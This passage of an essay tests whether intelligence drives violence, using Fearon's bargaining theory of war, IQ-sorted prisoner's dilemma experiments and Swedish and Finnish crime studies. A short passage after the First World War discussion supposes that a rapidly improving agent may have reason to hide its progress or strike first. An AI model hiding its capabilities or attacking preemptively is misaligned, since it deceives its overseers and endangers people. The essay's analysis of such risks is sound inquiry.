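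The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical about convergence in *Instrumental Divergence*, a paper Thorstad discusses. He asks what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were drawn at random. Such an agent may favour keeping its options open, but this need not lead it to disempower people, since doing so would leave it fewer others to interact with and might reduce its options. Gallow argues that very few convergent goals follow from assumptions this weak, and that predicting harmful power-seeking requires knowing more about what an agent wants.

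### Why fight when a deal would be cheaper?

An agent that finds a rival in its way could also make a deal. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the puzzle that states fight wars even though war harms both sides. Two rational states should be able to predict roughly what each would win in a war, agree on a similar division, and avoid the harm of fighting.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting destroys 10 worth of each side's resources. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Both prefer to war any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 and B the rest. The width of this range, 20, equals the total resources a war would destroy.

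The argument assumes that neither side likes gambling on war for its own sake and that they can divide the prize. Two princes cannot share a throne, but Fearon thinks states can usually solve this problem by adding money or other issues to the deal. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate building contracts without a war.

Being stronger does not by itself make A more likely to fight. If A's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent and both sides know it, the range moves to between 80 and 100, and A gets more without fighting. If intelligence makes an agent better at fighting, it may therefore lead to more intimidation but no more wars. B might see little difference between losing 80 in a war and handing it over under threat, but fewer people would die without a war.

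### Mistakes and bluffs

Now suppose A's chance is still 60 per cent but A believes it is 90 per cent. A demands at least 80 and B will concede no more than 70, so no deal is possible. Greater intelligence should prevent some of these wars. Fearon distinguishes leaders who disagree because they have different information from those who disagree because working out how a war will go is too hard for them. More able leaders would make fewer mistakes of the second kind.

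Fearon suggests that limits on people's reasoning may be more important than military secrets in causing disagreements about who would win a war. If leaders were fully rational and lacked only information about the enemy's strength, they would become less confident of victory when the enemy refused to back down. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had reasoned this way.

Intelligence could also make mistakes more dangerous by lowering the cost of war. If war costs each side 10, A has to overestimate its chances by more than 20 percentage points before there is no deal both sides would accept. If better weapons and planning cut the cost to 2 each, the range of acceptable deals shrinks to between 58 and 62, and an overestimate of more than 4 points rules out a deal. An agent that halved its errors while cutting the cost of war by four fifths could therefore end up fighting more often.

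Leaders may also fight because they cannot trust what the other side tells them. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, and A knows it has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. A does not know whether war would do 10 or 30 in damage to B, but thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is 30. B will let A have up to 70 if the damage is 10, and up to 90 if it is 30. A can therefore get 70 without risking war. If it demands 90, it has a 60 per cent chance of getting 90 and a 40 per cent chance of a war worth 50 to it after damage, for an average of 74. Because 74 is more than 70, A demands 90 and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war, without having made any error in reasoning.

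Asking B doesn't help, because B would claim to be ready for war whether or not it was. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning did little to change the German leaders' minds. States can make a threat more believable by mobilising troops, which a bluffer would be less willing to do, but this also makes war more likely.

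The war between Japan and Russia in 1904 shows why one well-informed side may not be enough to prevent war. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, and Japan had much better intelligence about the Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's. If Japan had shared what it knew, Russia might have compromised. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work. Better Russian analysts might have narrowed the disagreement about the odds without finding out everything Japan was hiding.

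A similar problem can make glory, Hobbes's third cause of conflict, an instrumental goal. Fearon argues that a small nation may fight a war it expects to lose to gain a reputation for being hard to conquer, and gives Finland and the Chechens as examples. A nation could do this without caring about honour for its own sake. It is hard to say whether greater intelligence would reduce wars over bluffs and reputations, because it could improve both lying and the detection of lies.

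### When a rival is growing stronger

War can break out even when both sides have perfect information. Suppose A and B now have a prize of 100 to divide in each of three rounds. Each side again loses 10 if they go to war, and the winner takes everything that remains. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it fights in the first round, but B is growing, so A's chance falls to 20 per cent from the second round onwards.

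If A attacks at once, it can expect 60 per cent of 300, less 10, which is 170. If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most 100 in the first round. After that, B could expect 80 per cent of the remaining 200, less 10, or 150, from fighting, so it will leave A no more than 50 over the last two rounds. A attacks because peace is worth at most 150 to it, which is less than 170.

A is not hostile to B and has made no mistake. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 180 of the 300 and B the other 120, since B can expect only 110 from war. But B would have to hand over 80 in the last two rounds, when it could no longer be forced to give more than 50, and A has no reason to believe B's promise to do so. In Fearon's account, a declining state in this position attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, and it may do so even if it never expects to be invaded.

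In this example, A attacks only if it foresees B's growth. If A does not notice that growth, it assumes that its chance of winning will stay at 60 per cent. It still values war at 170, but it accepts a 60–40 split in the first round because it expects 60 in every round, for a total of 180. It keeps the peace and ends up with no more than 110. This is the clearest support for the weak generator view, because better prediction gives an agent with no hostile drive a reason for violence. The support depends on a definition of hostile drive narrow enough to exclude A's desire for the prize.

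Intelligent agents could also find a way to avoid war. If B could limit its growth so that A's chance fell only to 35 per cent, peace could give A as much as 180 and A would have no reason to attack. European states sometimes did something similar by letting rivals make compensating gains after a conquest. Peace would also be possible if the damage from war exceeded 20 for each side, or if a third party could enforce B's promise. Bostrom's agent, whose final goals include keeping its promises, could solve the problem by itself, though states cannot inspect each other's goals.

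The First World War partly fits this pattern. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down over Serbia. He thinks the fear made them more willing to risk war.

If intelligence helps an agent win conflicts, an agent that is quickly becoming more intelligent is also becoming more powerful, even if it isn't building an army. Others may then have reason to attack it before it overtakes them, which may give it reason to hide its progress or strike first.

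An advantage in striking first creates a related problem. Suppose A's chance of winning is 75 per cent if it attacks and 45 per cent if B attacks, with costs still at 10 each. A will attack if peace gives it less than 65, and B will attack if peace gives A more than 55. Both would prefer an even split to a war in which they attacked at the same time, but neither can trust the other to stick to it. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare, since the European powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He expects a smaller first-strike advantage to narrow the range of possible deals and make other disputes harder to settle.

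### When trade beats force

Force is an agent's better option when the chance of winning, multiplied by the value of what will be left to win, exceeds the losses from fighting plus whatever the other side will reliably give without a fight. Trade becomes more attractive if the other side has skills that violence would destroy.

Suppose A could try to seize a farm whose harvest is worth 100, with a 90 per cent chance of success and a cost of 10. Only the farmer knows the land well, and without him the harvest would be worth 50. Seizing the farm is then worth 0.9 × 50 − 10 = 35 to A, so A does better to accept if the farmer offers goods worth 40 to be left alone. But if A is clever enough to learn to farm the land as well as he does, seizing it is worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80. The farmer could still avoid a fight by offering more than 80, but he would be paying tribute rather than trading.

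Intelligence therefore helps people find exchanges that benefit both sides, and a clever partner usually has more to offer, but intelligence also reduces an agent's need for partners. Trade should be safest between agents who are each good at something the other cannot easily learn, and least safe when one can do everything the other does, and at a lower cost.

Future dealings can also protect the weaker side. A merchant who cheats a customer today loses that customer's business for years, and a more far-sighted merchant should give more weight to that loss. This protection works only if the victim survives and can respond. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can rely on the threat of future retaliation, however long they expect to live in the same town, because the victim would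 be dead.

They need an effective sheriff, much like Hobbes's remedy of a government strong enough to punish anyone who broke an agreement. Hobbes thought people were roughly equally able to kill each other, since even the weakest could kill the strongest by trickery or by joining with others. An agent far more intelligent than everyone else might be able to defeat such alliances, and it would then have much less reason to obey the sheriff.

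## Do more intelligent players cooperate or exploit?

A far-sighted merchant keeps his customers by treating them honestly, but a clever one may also see more ways to cheat them. Economists have studied which effect is stronger by measuring people's intelligence and having them play games for money. Most of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who can each get a shorter sentence by betraying the other. Players A and B choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and earn points according to this table:

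| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 48 each | A gets 12, B gets 50 |
| **A defects** | A gets 50, B gets 12 | 25 each |

A earns more by defecting, whatever B does. A gets 50 instead of 48 if B cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if B defects. The same is true for B. If they play only once and care only about points, they will both defect and get 25 each, although they would each get 48 if both cooperated.

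### Why meeting again matters

Suppose A and B have a 75 per cent chance of playing another round after each one, so their game lasts four rounds on average. Suppose also that B cooperates until A defects, and defects in every round after that. If A always cooperates, it scores 48 points a round, for an average total of 4 × 48 = 192. If A defects from the start, it scores 50 in the first round and 25 in each later round, for an average total of 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. Defecting therefore gains A 2 points in the first round but leaves it with 67 fewer points overall, on average.

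If δ is the chance of another round, cooperating with this kind of partner pays when

48/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ),

which works out as δ ≥ 0.08. Even a small chance of meeting again is enough if A is sure that B will return its cooperation.

A usually can't be sure, because B may always defect. If A cooperates in the first round with such a partner, A loses 13 points, scoring 12 instead of 25. At a 75 per cent chance of another round, A risks 13 points to gain 67, so cooperating is worthwhile if at least 13/80 of possible partners, or about 16 per cent, will cooperate in return. At a 50 per cent chance, the game lasts only two rounds on average and the gain falls to 96 − 75 = 21. A then needs at least 13/34 of possible partners, or about 38 per cent, to cooperate in return.

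### Grouping players by intelligence

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) used these payoffs in an experiment with University of Warwick students. The students first took a Raven test, in which people find the missing piece of a visual pattern. Two days later, the researchers put those who had scored above the median in one session and the rest in another, without telling them why. The students then played the repeated game for up to 45 minutes with a series of anonymous partners from their own session.

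Among the 130 students who had a 75 per cent chance of another round, higher and lower scorers cooperated at similar rates in the first few games. The higher scorers then learned to cooperate 80 to 90 per cent of the time, while the lower scorers stayed at about 40 per cent.

The gap was much smaller among another 110 students, who had only a 50 per cent chance of another round. Cooperation in the lower-scoring sessions fell from about half of all choices to very little. It also fell or stayed roughly flat in three of the four higher-scoring sessions, but rose in the fourth. Proto and colleagues estimated that by the end about 60 per cent of the higher scorers followed a strategy of always defecting, compared with 77 per cent of the lower scorers. The higher scorers' willingness to cooperate therefore depended on what it earned them.

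These estimates also show which players were making a mistake. At a 50 per cent chance, only 23 per cent of the lower scorers would return cooperation, well below the 38 per cent needed, so those who always defected were choosing the best strategy for their group. But at a 75 per cent chance, 44 per cent of the lower scorers always defected even though more than half of their possible partners would have returned cooperation. These players would have earned about a quarter more per round by cooperating conditionally. Their mistake was harder to spot during the game because they saw only their own partners' choices, whereas the researchers could see everyone's.

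### What the lower scorers got wrong

Besides choosing poor strategies, lower scorers were more likely to defect right after both players had cooperated, which was not the best move under any of the strategies the researchers identified. Proto and colleagues compare this to goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. In one test of goal neglect, people read out letters from one side of a screen and have to switch to the other side when a minus sign appears. People with lower intelligence test scores more often ignore the sign.

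Players broke off mutual cooperation only about 2.5 per cent of the time overall, but small differences in the rate of this error can add up. Suppose two players start by cooperating and play four rounds, which gives them six later chances between them to defect. They cooperate throughout 89 per cent of the time if the risk of defection is 2 per cent at each chance, but only 61 per cent of the time if it is 8 per cent. A defection also tends to disrupt more than one round, because both groups usually answered it with another. The higher scorers, if anything, did so more consistently.

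The researchers tested their explanation with the stag hunt, a game in which breaking an agreement brings no immediate gain. Two players earn 48 each if they hunt a stag together, while a player who goes after a hare gets only 25. Both groups soon learned to hunt the stag and kept doing so. In another game, players could gain a few points immediately by breaking a compromise, and the higher scorers again did better. This suggests that lower scorers had particular trouble when a small gain now meant a larger loss later. If they had just been careless, they should have made more mistakes in the stag hunt too, although a mistake there is easier to notice because the player immediately loses 23 points.

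Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos distinguished two kinds of error in a later experiment, *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022). A player can lose track of the strategy, for example by forgetting that the partner has just defected, or can know the right move but carelessly make another. They attributed the first mainly to limited working memory and the second to inattention. A player can make either error without wanting to exploit the partner.

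*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) found a similar pattern across universities by combining repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. This is weaker evidence than the Warwick experiment because universities with high scores differ from others in many ways, including how well off their students are. At Warwick, the higher and lower scorers came from the same university and had similar personalities and cultural backgrounds.

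### When clever players meet less clever ones

Players who meet only others of similar ability have little chance to exploit anyone weaker, so Proto and colleagues also ran sessions at Warwick that mixed higher and lower scorers. The higher scorers earned more at first, but the two groups' earnings converged by the end. That would be unexpected if the higher scorers had learned to exploit the others.

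The 2022 experiment, with 214 participants in Heidelberg, compared mixed and separate groups. In roughly the first half of a session, people in mixed groups cooperated about 22 per cent more than people in lower-scoring groups and about 10 per cent less than people in higher-scoring ones. Lower scorers did better in mixed groups than in separate ones, while higher scorers did worse. The higher scorers also became less willing to cooperate again after a partner had defected. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which forgiveness is less beneficial when partners make more errors. On this account, the higher scorers were protecting themselves, though their response would still have hurt partners who defected by mistake.

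None of these players knew how their partners had scored. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2021) showed some players their own test score and their partner's approximate score. Among the 100 people who played the prisoner's dilemma, this made cooperation in the opening round less common, and the gap was about 15 percentage points by the tenth game. The drop came mainly from higher-scoring partners cooperating less. Lower-scoring partners behaved much the same with or without the disclosure, so they more often cooperated while their partner defected, which earned them 12 points.

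This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing clever people exploiting others, but the higher scorers may have defected for either of two reasons. They may have expected a less able partner to cooperate and hoped for 50 points, or they may have expected the partner to defect and wanted to avoid getting only 12. In the published version of the paper, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) favour the second explanation and say that higher scorers trusted less able partners less. Defecting did not significantly raise the higher scorers' earnings, and in later games they returned to cooperating about as often as players who had not seen any scores.

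In the battle of the sexes game, two players earn nothing unless they coordinate, but each prefers a different way of doing so. When a player's preferred outcome was worth 48 points to them and 25 to their partner, higher scorers who could see the scores insisted on their own preference more often, and their partners earned less as a result. This looks more like exploitation than distrust, since a player who gives way and gets 25 does better than one who gets nothing.

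But when the less favoured player would get only 12 points, knowing the scores had the opposite effect, and pairs more often settled on the outcome that the lower scorer preferred. If higher scorers had just been greedier, they should have pushed harder when they had more to lose by giving way. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that the large inequality made the two outcomes easier to tell apart, and that players then used the difference in scores to decide who should get more, perhaps as compensation. This explanation is a guess and would need a separate test.

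### Different wants, or a clearer view of what pays?

The higher scorers at Warwick did not cooperate more from the start, as they should have if intelligence made people kinder. When the researchers later asked some of them whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, their answers were similar to those of the lower scorers. The pattern of play is better evidence than these answers, because people are not always good at explaining their own motives.

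Proto and colleagues also grouped some students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and concern for others. More agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, before anyone had learned how their partners behaved, but the difference shrank with experience. Groups sorted by intelligence showed no difference at first but a large one later. Agreeableness therefore seems to affect what people want from the game, while intelligence mainly affects what they learn about it.

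Games that people play only once offer another test, because seeing further ahead cannot make cooperation more profitable when there is no next round. About half of players cooperate in these games anyway. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* proposes that more intelligent players better understand the features of the experiment that make defection rational. If so, the same ability could make people more cooperative in repeated games and less cooperative in single ones, without changing what they want.

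An experiment with trainee truck drivers fits this explanation less well. *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment* (Burks and colleagues, 2009) had the trainees play a trust game once, in which one person can send money to another, who can then send some back. According to Proto and colleagues, trainees with higher IQ scores sent more when they moved first. When they moved second, they sent more back to people who had been generous and less to people who had not. Sending money first can be a good bet if others are likely to return it, but someone who moves second and will never meet the partner again only loses money by sending some back. The more intelligent trainees may have cared more about fairness, or they may have applied a habit of returning favours more consistently. If they cared more about fairness, then intelligence is associated with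 a difference in what people want, but this would not show that intelligence causes the difference.

Overall, the games suggest that intelligence mostly affects how well players recognize which choices earn more points and how reliably they make those choices. This fits the amplifier view if most players are trying to earn points. It is also compatible with the weak generator view, because a player who cooperates only while it earns more points has a reason to stop when it no longer does.

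### Why defection is not violence

Defecting in these games exploits a partner, but it is very different from violence. At Warwick a point was worth 0.4 pence, so a player who betrayed a cooperating partner gained less than a penny and cost the partner about 14 pence. Nobody was hurt or frightened, and the players did not know who their partners were. Whether someone defects in such a game may not predict whether they would rob someone or throw a punch when insulted.

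Defection also does not show that a player wants to harm anyone, because it always earns more in that round. A better test of the strong generator view would be a game in which players could pay to destroy a partner's money and get nothing in return. A player who wanted only money would never do this, so if more intelligent players did it more often, that would suggest they wanted the harm itself.

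Testing the weak generator view requires a different game, in which a player can strike first and leave the other unable to respond, as Fearon's gunslingers could. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the victim of a defection can retaliate by defecting in the next round, if there is one. Players who learn to cooperate because they foresee retaliation might also foresee the advantage of making it impossible.

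## Are more intelligent people less violent?

Defecting in a game and losing a partner a few pence is very different from physical violence, so researchers who want to study violence itself use court records, surveys and psychological assessments. In most of these studies, violent people have somewhat lower IQs on average, although the great majority of people with low IQs are not violent. Intelligence might explain the pattern, but so might family background or the way police and courts deal with suspects.

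### How strong is the link?

The psychobiologist Ángel Romero-Martínez and two colleagues published a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, in the journal *Intelligence* in 2026. They narrowed more than 5,000 articles to 131 studies, according to *People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores* (Dolan, 2026). They compared 1,860 violent people with 3,888 non-violent ones, and separately calculated the correlation between IQ and aggression among 33,118 people. The violent group scored lower on both verbal and non-verbal tests, and the gap was wider when its members also had a mental or personality disorder.

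The size of that gap is less certain. RePEc, an index of research papers, lists a published correction to the meta-analysis. According to a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Analysis of the intelligence quotient and its contribution to reactive violence*, the correction cut the difference from 1.86 standard deviations (about 28 IQ points) to 0.57 (about 9 points). The post is a weak source, but the smaller figure is much easier to believe because the gap in Swedish court records is about 10 points.

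The correlations ranged from −0.09 to −0.20, so differences in IQ are associated with only about 1 to 4 per cent of the variation in aggression. If both traits followed a bell curve, 53 to 56 of every 100 people with above-average IQs would be less aggressive than average, compared with 50 if there were no link. For comparison, *Assessing Patterns of Anti-Social and Risky Behaviour in the Millennium Cohort Study* cites a 1978 meta-analysis that found a correlation of −0.09 between social class and crime.

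Romero-Martínez told Dolan that a lower IQ does not mean a person will be violent, and that he wants people to use the findings to improve rehabilitation rather than to label anyone. He and his colleagues link low IQ mainly to reactive violence, and some of the studies they pooled measured general hostility or poor anger control rather than assaults. The meta-analysis is therefore decent evidence that more intelligent people lose their tempers less often, but it provides little evidence about whether they plan fewer attacks.

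People outside courts and clinics show a similar pattern. *Association between intelligence quotient and violence perpetration in the English general population* (Jacob, Haro and Koyanagi, 2019) used a 2007 survey that estimated adults' IQs from a reading test and asked whether they had been in a fight or deliberately hit anyone. The sample was nearly 7,000 people and the questions covered the previous five years, according to Stewart-Williams in *Smarter People Are Less Violent*. Among those with IQs of 70 to 79, 16.3 per cent reported violence, compared with 2.9 per cent in a higher band. That is a large relative difference, but five out of six people in the lower band reported no violence. The survey also treated a single slap the same as a serious beating, and a reading test partly measures schooling.

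### Comparing brothers

The best evidence on whether family background explains the link comes from Sweden. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) matched military records to court records for 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975. The army tested the men's cognitive ability at conscription, when they were about 18. The researchers counted any conviction for violent crime up to 2009, including assault, threats, robbery and homicide but not sexual offences.

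The army sorted scores into nine bands, each worth about 7.5 IQ points. The researchers' model assumes that men's underlying tendency towards a violent conviction follows a bell curve, and that men above a certain threshold get convicted. Each higher band was associated with a tendency 0.19 standard deviations lower. Suppose a man with an average score has a 6 per cent chance of a violent conviction. A man 15 IQ points below him would then have a 12 per cent chance, so most men with that lower score would still never be convicted of a violent crime. A man 15 points above average would have about a 3 per cent chance.

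Adjusting for family income, town size and whether a boy lived with a single mother hardly changed the result, from −0.19 to −0.18. But tax records don't include whether parents read to their children or beat them. Brothers who grow up together share much of this background, so Frisell and colleagues checked whether the brother with the higher score was also less likely to have a conviction. If family background explained everything, brothers' scores should not predict which of them became violent.

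The table gives the results for pairs of brothers. The last two columns show what the researchers would have expected if family background played no part and the test were 90 or 80 per cent reliable.

| Pairs compared | Observed coefficient | Expected at 90% reliability | Expected at 80% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-brothers who grew up apart | −0.16 | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| Half-brothers who grew up together | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.16 |
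| Full brothers | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

The link was weaker between brothers who had more in common, and between full brothers it was about half as strong as in the whole population. With a coefficient of −0.10, the man in the earlier example who was 15 points below average would have a 9 per cent chance of a conviction instead of 12 per cent, and the man who was 15 points above average would have a 4 per cent chance instead of 3 per cent.

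Some of the fall comes from errors in the test, so family background explains less than half of the link. A man may score poorly, for example, because he slept badly the night before. Brothers tend to have similar ability, so such errors account for a larger share of the difference between their scores. If errors make up 10 per cent of the variation in scores across the population, they make up about 20 per cent of the variation between full brothers. The expected columns allow for this. The observed −0.10 is about 60 to 70 per cent of what the researchers would have expected without family confounding, so most of the link remains.

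The remaining link need not be an effect of intelligence. Full brothers share only about half of the genes that vary between people, and genes may affect both test scores and violence. *Sons’ Intelligence Linked to Fathers’ Criminal History*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study of more than a million Swedish men in which the sons of men with criminal records had lower cognitive ability. The researchers attributed this to genes that fathers and sons share rather than to the fathers' behaviour. Frisell and colleagues point out that impulsivity and executive function are about as heritable as intelligence, so either could account for some of the link found when comparing brothers. For example, a boy with poor self-control might do badly on tests and also get into fights.

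Comparing brothers can make some kinds of confounding worse, because only brothers with different scores affect the result. If one brother scores far below the other, something unusual may have happened to him, such as a serious illness, and that could have changed his behaviour too. The Swedish results are good evidence that shared family background does not fully explain the link between intelligence and violence, but they cannot show how much violence a rise in intelligence would prevent.

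### Very low and very high scores

A straight-line trend could hide a different pattern at the extremes. In Sweden, convictions fell with every step up in ability, with no sign that violence rose again at the top. Men in the lowest and highest bands had slightly fewer convictions than the researchers' model predicted.

Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, compared intelligence with nine measures of offending from official records among Finnish men born in 1987. Stewart-Williams, in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, notes that this cohort includes more than 20,000 men, nearly all those born in Finland that year. The relationship was mostly a straight line, with some signs of a curve at the very lowest and highest scores. The curve at the top may reflect the line flattening out rather than crime rising again, because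 a rate already close to zero has little room to fall.

We can't learn much about exceptionally intelligent people from either cohort. About one person in 1,700 has an IQ of about 149 or higher, so the Finnish cohort would include about a dozen such men. The larger Swedish cohort should include several hundred, but the army's test put them in the same band as everyone else above about 126.

### Oleson's high-IQ offenders

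The criminologist J. C. Oleson studied exceptionally intelligent people and got a very different result. In *High-IQ Crime*, Oleson describes a postal survey that asked 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7 whether they had ever committed any of 72 offences. *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores* (Oleson and Chappell, 2012) compares their answers about violence with those of 756 controls. The high-IQ group was more likely to report violent offences and reported more of them. It also had more arrests but fewer convictions.

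Oleson drew his high-IQ group from a society for people who score in the top 0.1 per cent, elite universities, and British and American prisons. Including prisoners makes it hard to estimate how common crime is among intelligent people. Suppose that 10 per cent of people outside prison have committed a violent crime, whatever their IQ. If one person in twenty in the high-IQ sample comes from a prison, and all these prisoners have been violent, the sample's rate rises to 14.5 per cent even though intelligence has no effect. People who join a high-IQ society may also be unusual in other ways. One member told Oleson how isolated he had felt, even at a school that selected its pupils for intelligence.

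The controls, who filled in their questionnaires in 2004, seven years after the high-IQ group, were not typical either. Their average IQ was 115.4, higher than that of about 85 per cent of people, so the study compares extremely intelligent people with fairly intelligent ones. Even if its results were accurate, they would not contradict the finding that people with average IQs are less violent than those with low IQs.

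Oleson and Chappell's definition of violence is also too broad. Their eight violent crimes include robbery, serious assault, kidnapping and homicide, but also attempted suicide, carrying a concealed weapon and constructing an explosive device. A chemistry student who sets off a homemade bomb in an empty field would count as violent, even though he attacked nobody. The broad definition doesn't explain all of their results, though, because offenders with higher IQs also tended to commit more robberies, kidnappings and homicides.

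But those crimes are so rare that a few dishonest answers could create the pattern. If 1 per cent of the high-IQ group claimed a killing as a joke or a boast, about five of its 465 members would be wrongly counted as killers. An anonymous survey can uncover crimes that the police never hear of, but nobody can check the answers.

Oleson's 44 follow-up interviews are more useful because they suggest how intelligence might contribute to a crime. One prisoner had lost his job at a management consulting firm. At 43, with no criminal record and no criminal friends to advise him, he carried out what he called a feasibility study and started robbing banks. He planned to stop after the third robbery, but the police caught him at it. Intelligence helped him plan the robberies, but he had been intelligent throughout his law-abiding career, so unemployment is a better explanation for why he started.

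Another respondent thought that very intelligent people break the law for the same reasons as everyone else, except that they also see through lawmakers' hypocrisy and may decide that life, and therefore law, is meaningless. Oleson suggests that high intelligence may in this way dissolve the ties that keep most people from crime. If he is right, intelligence can sometimes remove a restraint, but that isn't the same as creating a wish to harm, since someone who thinks laws are meaningless still needs a reason to attack anyone.

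### Do intelligent offenders avoid conviction?

The high-IQ group's combination of more arrests and fewer convictions might mean that intelligent suspects are good at talking their way out of trouble, have better lawyers, or exaggerate how often they were arrested. Frisell and colleagues think similar advantages probably explain part of their own result. They suggest that less able offenders may be easier for the police to identify, may be more truthful, and may do worse under questioning and in court.

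We can work out how large this bias would have to be to explain the whole difference in convictions. In the earlier example, the man 15 points below average had a 12 per cent chance of a conviction and the man 15 points above average had less than a 3 per cent chance. If the two men were equally violent, the courts would have to convict the less able man more than four times as often. For two brothers 30 points apart, the courts would have to convict the less able brother about twice as often. A factor of four across all violent crime seems too large to me, but a factor of two is not absurd, given how many fights never reach a court.

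The English survey did not depend on the police, and it still found much more violence among people with lower scores. *The Role of Dynamic Risk and Protective Factors in Predicting Violent Recidivism* cites a review that linked lower intelligence with delinquency in both official records and self-reports. Intelligent people may be more careful about what they admit in self-reports, but concealment could explain both sets of results only if they hid their violence from interviewers as well as the police.

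Studies of prisoners provide another check, because everyone in them has already been convicted. *Individual and group IQ predict inmate violence*, a study in a large southern US state, found that IQ was still related to violence inside prison. But *Low intellectual ability does not predict violent crime* found no link in a sample of military offenders. Samples like these are hard to interpret, because armies often turn away people with low scores and offenders differ from other people in many ways besides intelligence.

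### Why might intelligent people be less violent?

Foresight is the most obvious explanation. People who can picture the arrest, the trial and the lost job have more reason to walk away from a fight. Similarly, the higher scorers in the Warwick games cooperated much more when they were likely to meet the same partner again. If foresight is the main reason, the link should be weakest where violence brings no punishment. The Swedish, Finnish and English studies all come from countries with working courts, so they can't test this.

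Foresight should also prevent some planned crimes, and the Swedish figures weakly suggest that it does. Among the brothers, the average score on the nine-band scale was 5.2 for men without a violent conviction, 3.8 for men convicted of assault and 3.6 for men convicted of robbery. Robbery is usually more deliberate than assault, so these figures are evidence against the idea that lower IQ is linked only to impulsive violence. But conviction records leave out robbers who weren't caught, and the most careful planners may be among them, or may have turned to fraud, which pays better and requires no violence.

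Verbal skill may help people settle an argument before it becomes a fight. Someone who can explain why he is angry, or make a joke at the right moment, has an alternative to hitting. *Remarkable Differential Verbal and Non-Verbal/Performance Cognitive Profiles in Homicide and Sexual Offenders* (Urruela, Pérez-Reigosa and colleagues, 2025), a study of 140 people, found lower verbal scores among homicide offenders than among controls. But verbal skill is probably only part of the explanation. Romero-Martínez's violent group also did worse on non-verbal tests, which a difference in verbal skill would not predict. Jacklin's *Does high verbal intelligence help prevent future juvenile delinquency?* reports a study of young people in the justice system in which high verbal intelligence was unrelated to delinquency.

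School could be another link between intelligence and violence. Oleson describes the criminologist Travis Hirschi's theory that children who struggle with lessons feel less attached to their teachers and have less of a future to lose. On this account, the harm comes from how school treats children with low scores, and a school might prevent it by finding something they are good at. Some studies have found that the link between IQ and delinquency weakens when researchers compare pupils with similar grades. Frisell and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because many things besides intelligence affect both grades and delinquency. They also note that low IQ and behaviour problems already go together before children start school, so school cannot be the only cause.

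A brain injury could lower someone's intelligence test score and separately weaken his self-control. Gheorghe, Comes-Fayos and colleagues (2025) investigated this possibility in men who had been violent towards their partners, in *Traumatic Brain Injury Effects on Neuropsychological Measures and Recidivism*. A boy who hits his head in a car crash may become slower at puzzles and quicker to lose his temper. Comparing him with his uninjured brother would not remove this confounding, and the difference between them could easily look like an effect of intelligence.

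Violence might also lower people's scores. An aggressive boy who skips school learns less, and an angry conscript may not try on an army test. Swedish courts can convict people from the age of 15, so some of the men had a conviction before they took the test at 18. Other studies have found that IQ measured in childhood predicts violence many years later, so it is unlikely that the whole link comes from violence lowering scores. But a child may already be aggressive and hard to test at five.

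Living in a dangerous place could also be part of the explanation. *Intelligence in early adulthood and subsequent risk of assault* followed about 1.12 million Swedish men to study whether those with low IQs were more likely to be hospitalized as assault victims. If men with low IQs are more often both attackers and victims, some of their violence may be a response to threats that men with better jobs in quieter areas rarely face, and a more intelligent man in the same position might fight just as often.

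I think foresight and better alternatives probably explain some of the link, because they fit both the game results and the evidence that lower IQ is associated mainly with reactive violence. But no study here can separate these factors from self-control, which overlaps with intelligence and could explain much of the same pattern.

### What the correlation rules out

Violent people have lower IQs on average, whereas we would expect them to have higher ones if greater intelligence usually made people more violent. This rules out a strong tendency for intelligence to increase violence among ordinary people in countries like Sweden and England. A weaker tendency could still exist if restraint outweighs it. The evidence also doesn't show what would happen far above the human range, since even Oleson's sample extends only slightly in that direction.

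The weak generator view is easier to reconcile with this evidence than the strong one. It predicts that intelligent people will use force when it is an effective way to get what they want, and for most people in a modern European country it is a poor one. An intelligent man who wants money can become an accountant, which is much less risky than robbery. Court records also tend to miss people who have others commit violence for them, such as a general or head of state who orders an attack.

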